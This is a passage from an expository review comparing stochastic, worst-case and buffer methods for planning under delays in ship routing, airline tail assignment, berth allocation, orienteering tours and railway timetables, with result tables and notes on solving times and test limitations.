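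In one problem, with two producing and three consuming ports, the average-time plan led to a stock-out in 55.6% of scenarios. The buffer, the stochastic plan with a penalty of 25 and the worst-case plan with two delays each reduced this to between 2.6% and 4.0%, and added only 1% or 2% to the routing cost. For this problem, allowing for delays mattered far more than the choice between expected cost and worst case.

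### The three hardest problems

The ranking changed for the three problems that some methods couldn't solve fully. The table gives the routing cost and the chance of a stock-out for each.

| Plan | First problem | Second problem | Third problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average times | 1.00, 19.8% | 1.00, 43.2% | 1.00, 26.2% |
| Stochastic, penalty 25 | 1.00, 18.4% | 1.05, 1.8% | 1.31, 8.8% |
| Worst-case, three delays | 1.10, 10.4% | 1.05, 0.0% | 1.05, 10.0% |
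| 10% stock buffer | 1.05, 18.4% | 1.00, 15.6% | 1.05, 20.8% |

In the second problem, the worst-case plan had no stock-outs in 1,000 scenarios and cost the same to run as the stochastic plan. In the third, it was much cheaper than the stochastic plan and almost as reliable. The plain buffer, which did well on the other 18 problems, had a stock-out rate of at least 15% on all three.

The stochastic plan's difficulties were partly computational. Rodrigues and colleagues had to use a search that improves a plan step by step, with a time limit on each step. The plans it found with a penalty of 25 could have been between 13% and 39% worse than the best possible, whereas the worst-case plans were optimal for their own objective. The comparison is still fair for a planner with the same computer and deadline, but three problems are too few to show which method is better for large networks.

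### Assigning aircraft at Air France

Airlines have a similar problem with aircraft, because a late arrival delays the next flight that the same aircraft operates. Baty and Parmentier (2026), in *Managing delay in tail assignment*, studied how Air France decides which aircraft should operate which flights about a week ahead. The timetable is already fixed, so the planner can't add a margin by moving a departure. But pairing an arrival with a later departure leaves more slack between them, and slack works as a safety margin. The delay passed on to the next flight is

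max(arrival delay − slack, 0).

If an aircraft lands 40 minutes late and has 25 minutes of slack, its next flight is ready to leave 15 minutes late. That flight may be delayed further, and some of the total delay may carry over to the flight after it.

Baty and Parmentier minimised the operating cost, which is mainly fuel, plus the average cost of delay over a set of scenarios. Each extra minute costs more as a delay gets longer, because long delays lead to missed connections, compensation and overtime. They used 129 problems from late 2022, with 60 to 600 flights and 4 to 20 aircraft each. The baseline was a plan that minimised operating cost alone. The table compares the stochastic plans based on 100 scenarios with this baseline.

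| Number of flights | Operating cost | Delay cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 200 | +5.6% | −70% | −45% |
| 201 to 400 | +37% | −84% | −71% |
| More than 400 | +7.9% | −89% | −77% |
| All 129 problems | +21% | −79% | −62% |

The saving is large because the baseline is so exposed to delay. Judging from the percentages, delays made up roughly two-thirds of its total cost in the smallest problems and nearly nine-tenths in the others. An airline wouldn't knowingly use such a plan, and Air France normally adds time between flights by lengthening the turn time, the time allowed for getting an aircraft ready to leave again. Baty and Parmentier left these buffers out of the baseline because they often make it impossible to operate every flight with the available aircraft, and staff then have to correct the plan by hand. They acknowledge that omitting the buffers makes the baseline's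 operating costs unrealistically low.

The 62% is therefore the gain over a plan that ignores delays. The gain over Air France's fixed buffers could be much smaller, but the study doesn't measure it or include a worst-case plan. It does argue against a uniform margin on practical grounds, since an airline may not have enough aircraft to add one everywhere. A planner who assigns a cost to delay can leave more slack where a delay would spread furthest and less where it would do little harm.

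Plans based on a single scenario reduced the total cost by 60%, compared with 62% for plans based on 100 scenarios, probably because even one scenario contains hundreds of delays, one for each flight. The quality of the search mattered more than the number of scenarios. When Baty and Parmentier used a simpler way of choosing among the candidate routes, plans based on 100 scenarios saved only 49%. Both sets of plans had the same objective and probabilities, so the difference of 13 percentage points is entirely due to the search.

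### Berths for ships that may be late

In *An exact robust approach for the integrated berth allocation and quay crane scheduling problem*, Rodrigues and Agra tested worst-case plans for a port where ships may arrive late. The planner assigns each ship a position along the quay before knowing when it will arrive, then schedules the cranes after the ships arrive. They measured each plan by the total time ships spend in port, counted from their actual arrival.

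A late ship can reduce the total time ships spend in port, because it may leave the cranes free for others. In one small example, four ships share two cranes, and two different berth plans both give a total of 10 periods in port if every ship is on time. Under the first plan, the total rises to 11 if the third ship is two periods late. Under the second, the total never exceeds 10 when one ship is two periods late, and it falls to 8 or 9 if that ship is the second, third or fourth. The second plan therefore protects against this kind of delay without adding time in port when every ship is punctual. The longest delays aren't always the worst when several ships compete for the same equipment, so a planner can't find the worst case just by assuming that every ship is as late as possible.

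Rodrigues and Agra tested the worst-case plan on five real problems. They compared it with a plan based on the expected arrival times and with perfect information, where they made a new plan for each scenario knowing the arrival times. They divided the ships into three groups by arrival time and allowed at most one ship in each group to be one or two periods late. The figures are total periods in port.

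| Ships | Average: worst-case plan | Average: expected-arrival plan | Average: perfect information | Largest: worst-case plan | Largest: expected-arrival plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 26.5 | 26.1 | 27 | 27 |
| 8 | 39.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 41 | 41 |
| 10 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 56 | 60 |
| 12 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 60.6 | 63 | 69 |
| 15 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 76 | 78 |

The worst-case plan had the lower average in four of the five problems and a lower maximum in three. Rodrigues and Agra didn't test a stochastic plan, but no plan made in advance can have a lower average than one made with the arrival times known. Based on their results for perfect information, a stochastic plan could have improved on the worst-case plan's average by at most about 0.2 periods. The choice of berths probably mattered so little because the port can reschedule its cranes once ships arrive.

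However, the averages give every scenario the same weight, which makes lateness very common. With 15 ships, each group of five has 11 possibilities, because either no ship is late or one of the five is late by one or two periods. The three groups therefore give 11³ = 1,331 scenarios. Every ship is on time in only one of them, and about 75% have a late ship in all three groups. The difference between the plans would be smaller at a port where most ships arrive on time. The comparison is good evidence that worst-case planning cost this port very little, but weaker evidence that it would lower the average under realistic probabilities.

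### A tour with limited fuel

Evers, Glorie and colleagues (2012) directly compared stochastic and worst-case plans in *The Orienteering Problem under Uncertainty*. In their problem, a traveller chooses which places to visit, and in what order, before returning to base. Each place has a value, and the fuel or time needed for each leg is uncertain. Their two examples are a drone photographing targets and a tourist visiting the sights.

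The test problem has eight places and a capacity of 20 units. Each leg's requirement is equally likely to take any value within a known range. Evers and colleagues made 11 worst-case tours, each guarding against a different share of every leg's largest deviation, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They also made 10 stochastic tours, each from a different sample of eight scenarios, and then tested every tour of both kinds on 10,000 scenarios.

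| Tour | Planned value | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70 | 61.5 |
| Worst-case, half the largest deviation | 55 | 62.6 |
| Worst-case, the full largest deviation | 50 | 60.6 |
| Best stochastic tour (three tied) | 80, 110 or 120 | 63.6 |
| Worst stochastic tour | 135 | 57.4 |

The best stochastic tour scored about 1.6% more than the best worst-case tour. Three of the ten samples gave a tour with this top score, and their planned values were 80, 110 and 120. But only five of the ten stochastic tours beat the best worst-case tour, which scored 62.6, and the average over all ten was 61.6. A planner who made one stochastic tour from eight scenarios, without testing it, could easily have done worse than with the best worst-case tour. Finding the best worst-case tour also required testing, because the 11 worst-case tours scored between 50.0 and 62.6, and the planner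 needed the 10,000 test scenarios to find that guarding against half the largest deviation worked best.

Evers and colleagues also gave the two kinds of tour different forms of recourse. A traveller on a worst-case tour could add places at the end if fuel remained, and these additions accounted for 7.7 of the best tour's score of 62.6. A traveller on a stochastic tour could only cut the tour short. The difference in scores therefore reflects these rules as well as the objectives.

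The tours also suit different users. The best worst-case tour could be completed as planned in 99.8% of scenarios. The stochastic tours include more places than the traveller can expect to reach, so they are more like ordered lists of places to visit than plans to be completed in full. One with a planned value of 110 lost an average of 46 because the traveller had to turn back early. Evers and colleagues recommend the worst-case method for military drones, whose operators need to be confident of completing the mission, and the stochastic method for tourists, who can accept missing a museum.

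### Railway timetables

Railway planners add spare minutes to a timetable so that one late train doesn't delay the others. *Fast Approaches to Improve the Robustness of a Railway Timetable* (Fischetti, Salvagnin and Zanette, 2007) compares four ways of distributing this time, using real cases from the Italian company Trenitalia. The methods combine linear programming with ideas from stochastic programming and robust optimisation.

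They started from an existing timetable, adjusted its times to make it less sensitive to delay, and tested the result with a separate simulation. The simulation gives each train a random total delay and spreads it over the sections of track. It keeps the trains in their planned order and allows no cancellations, because the aim is a timetable that absorbs ordinary delays without staff intervening. They used the same simulation for all the timetables, so no timetable was tested with the method that produced it.

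Two of the methods were very fast and produced timetables about as robust as those from standard stochastic programming, which was very slow. The fast methods use ideas from both schools, so this result doesn't favour either one. It suggests that a simpler model can give planners most of the benefit of a full stochastic one, as the plain buffer did for the ships.

### The cost of computing a plan

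Adding delay scenarios can greatly increase solving time. In Baty and Parmentier's tests, a standard solver found the best plan for all 129 problems in an average of 5 seconds without any scenarios. With one scenario, it solved only 79 within an hour, and with ten, only 51. It solved none of the largest problems when any scenarios were included.

They therefore used column generation, a method that starts with a few possible routes for each aircraft and adds others only if they could lower the total cost. This gives a lower limit on the cost of any plan, and they then searched for an actual plan with a cost close to that limit. The table gives the average time for column generation alone.

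| Scenarios | All problems | More than 400 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 10 | 15 minutes | 73 minutes |
| 50 | 27 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 100 | 46 minutes | 4.0 hours |

Using a hundred times as many scenarios took only about five times as long, so the number of flights was the greater obstacle. For the largest problems with 100 scenarios, the further search added three hours on average, and the slowest search took over nine. The plans it found were within 0.5% of the lower limit on average. These times are acceptable for a plan made a week ahead, but not for one that staff have to revise during the day. An airline short of time could also use fewer scenarios, since a single scenario gave almost the full saving.

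For the 18 ship-routing problems that every method solved, worst-case planning was faster.

| Ship-routing plan | Average solving time |
|---|---|
| Average times | 15 seconds |
| Worst-case, one delay | 26 seconds |
| 10% stock buffer | 49 seconds |
| Worst-case, three delays | 139 seconds |
| Stochastic, penalty 25 | 326 seconds |
| Stochastic with CVaR, penalty 25 | 877 seconds |

Worst-case planning can be slow. In the berth study, the exact method took 35 seconds for seven ships, about four hours for ten or twelve, and more than six hours for fifteen. To find the worst arrivals for a given berth plan, the computer may have to solve a crane-scheduling problem for every scenario. One full check of 1,331 scenarios took 44 minutes. Rodrigues and Agra shortened the check with quick rules for assigning cranes. If a rule produces a schedule that is no worse than the current worst case, the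 computer can dismiss that scenario without looking for the best schedule. The rules eliminated about 93% of scenarios. Planning for a few ships at a time solved the largest real problem in 20 minutes, but it can't guarantee the best plan.

In all these studies, planning for uncertainty takes more computing than planning with average times. Whether the stochastic or the worst-case model takes longer depends on how hard it is to evaluate each scenario and how many the method has to examine.

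### Delays that the tests leave out

Rodrigues and colleagues drew their test scenarios from the same distribution they had given the stochastic model. The worst-case model used only the average travel times and a maximum delay. The test therefore shows how well the stochastic plan performs when its probabilities are right. A haulier who tested the truck's margins on simulated voyages with 5% of ships late would likewise find that leaving no margin was cheapest, because the 5% estimate led to that choice in the first place. If 25% of ships were late, full cover would be cheapest in the same test.

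Evers and colleagues also used the same distribution for planning and testing. Rodrigues and colleagues report that earlier comparisons on related problems found that stochastic models do well when the assumed distribution is correct, but not necessarily when it is wrong.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management*, studied when to hold flights on the ground because the destination airport may be too busy to receive them. Waiting on the ground is cheaper than circling in the air, but holding a flight too long wastes landing capacity. They trained a model to forecast the capacity of 30 large American airports up to 12 hours ahead, then compared a stochastic plan based on the forecast with a distributionally robust plan that guarded against every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the forecast.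 When they reduced the airports' capacity to imitate a wrong forecast, the distributionally robust plan did up to 15.6% better than the stochastic one. The uncertain quantity was airport capacity instead of arrival time, but the result supports the view that tests in which the forecast distribution is correct make stochastic plans look better than they would be in use.

The quality of a worst-case plan also depends on how its uncertainty set is built. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) compared ways of building these sets, using recorded travel times on a Chicago street network with 1,318 links. Two methods used the same budget and records, but one produced significantly worse routes. The result of testing one worst-case plan may therefore reflect its uncertainty set as much as worst-case planning in general.

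Several of the tests also leave out delays with a common cause, such as a storm that slows every ship at once. Rodrigues and colleagues treat travel times as independent, and the berth study allows only one late ship in each group. Baty and Parmentier's scenarios can include delays that occur together, but their study had no worst-case plan to compare. A storm could change the ranking in the ship-routing test, because the buffer and worst-case plans both rely on most ships arriving at roughly the expected time.

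None of these comparisons follows two planners through a season of real arrivals, with both starting from the same records and equally free to change their plans. Rodrigues and colleagues keep the routes fixed for all 30 days, and Air France's aircraft keep their assignments all week, although in practice a planner would revise both as news came in. The tests of ships, aircraft and tours also don't examine a planner who has only a dozen past arrivals from which to estimate both the probabilities and the longest delay.
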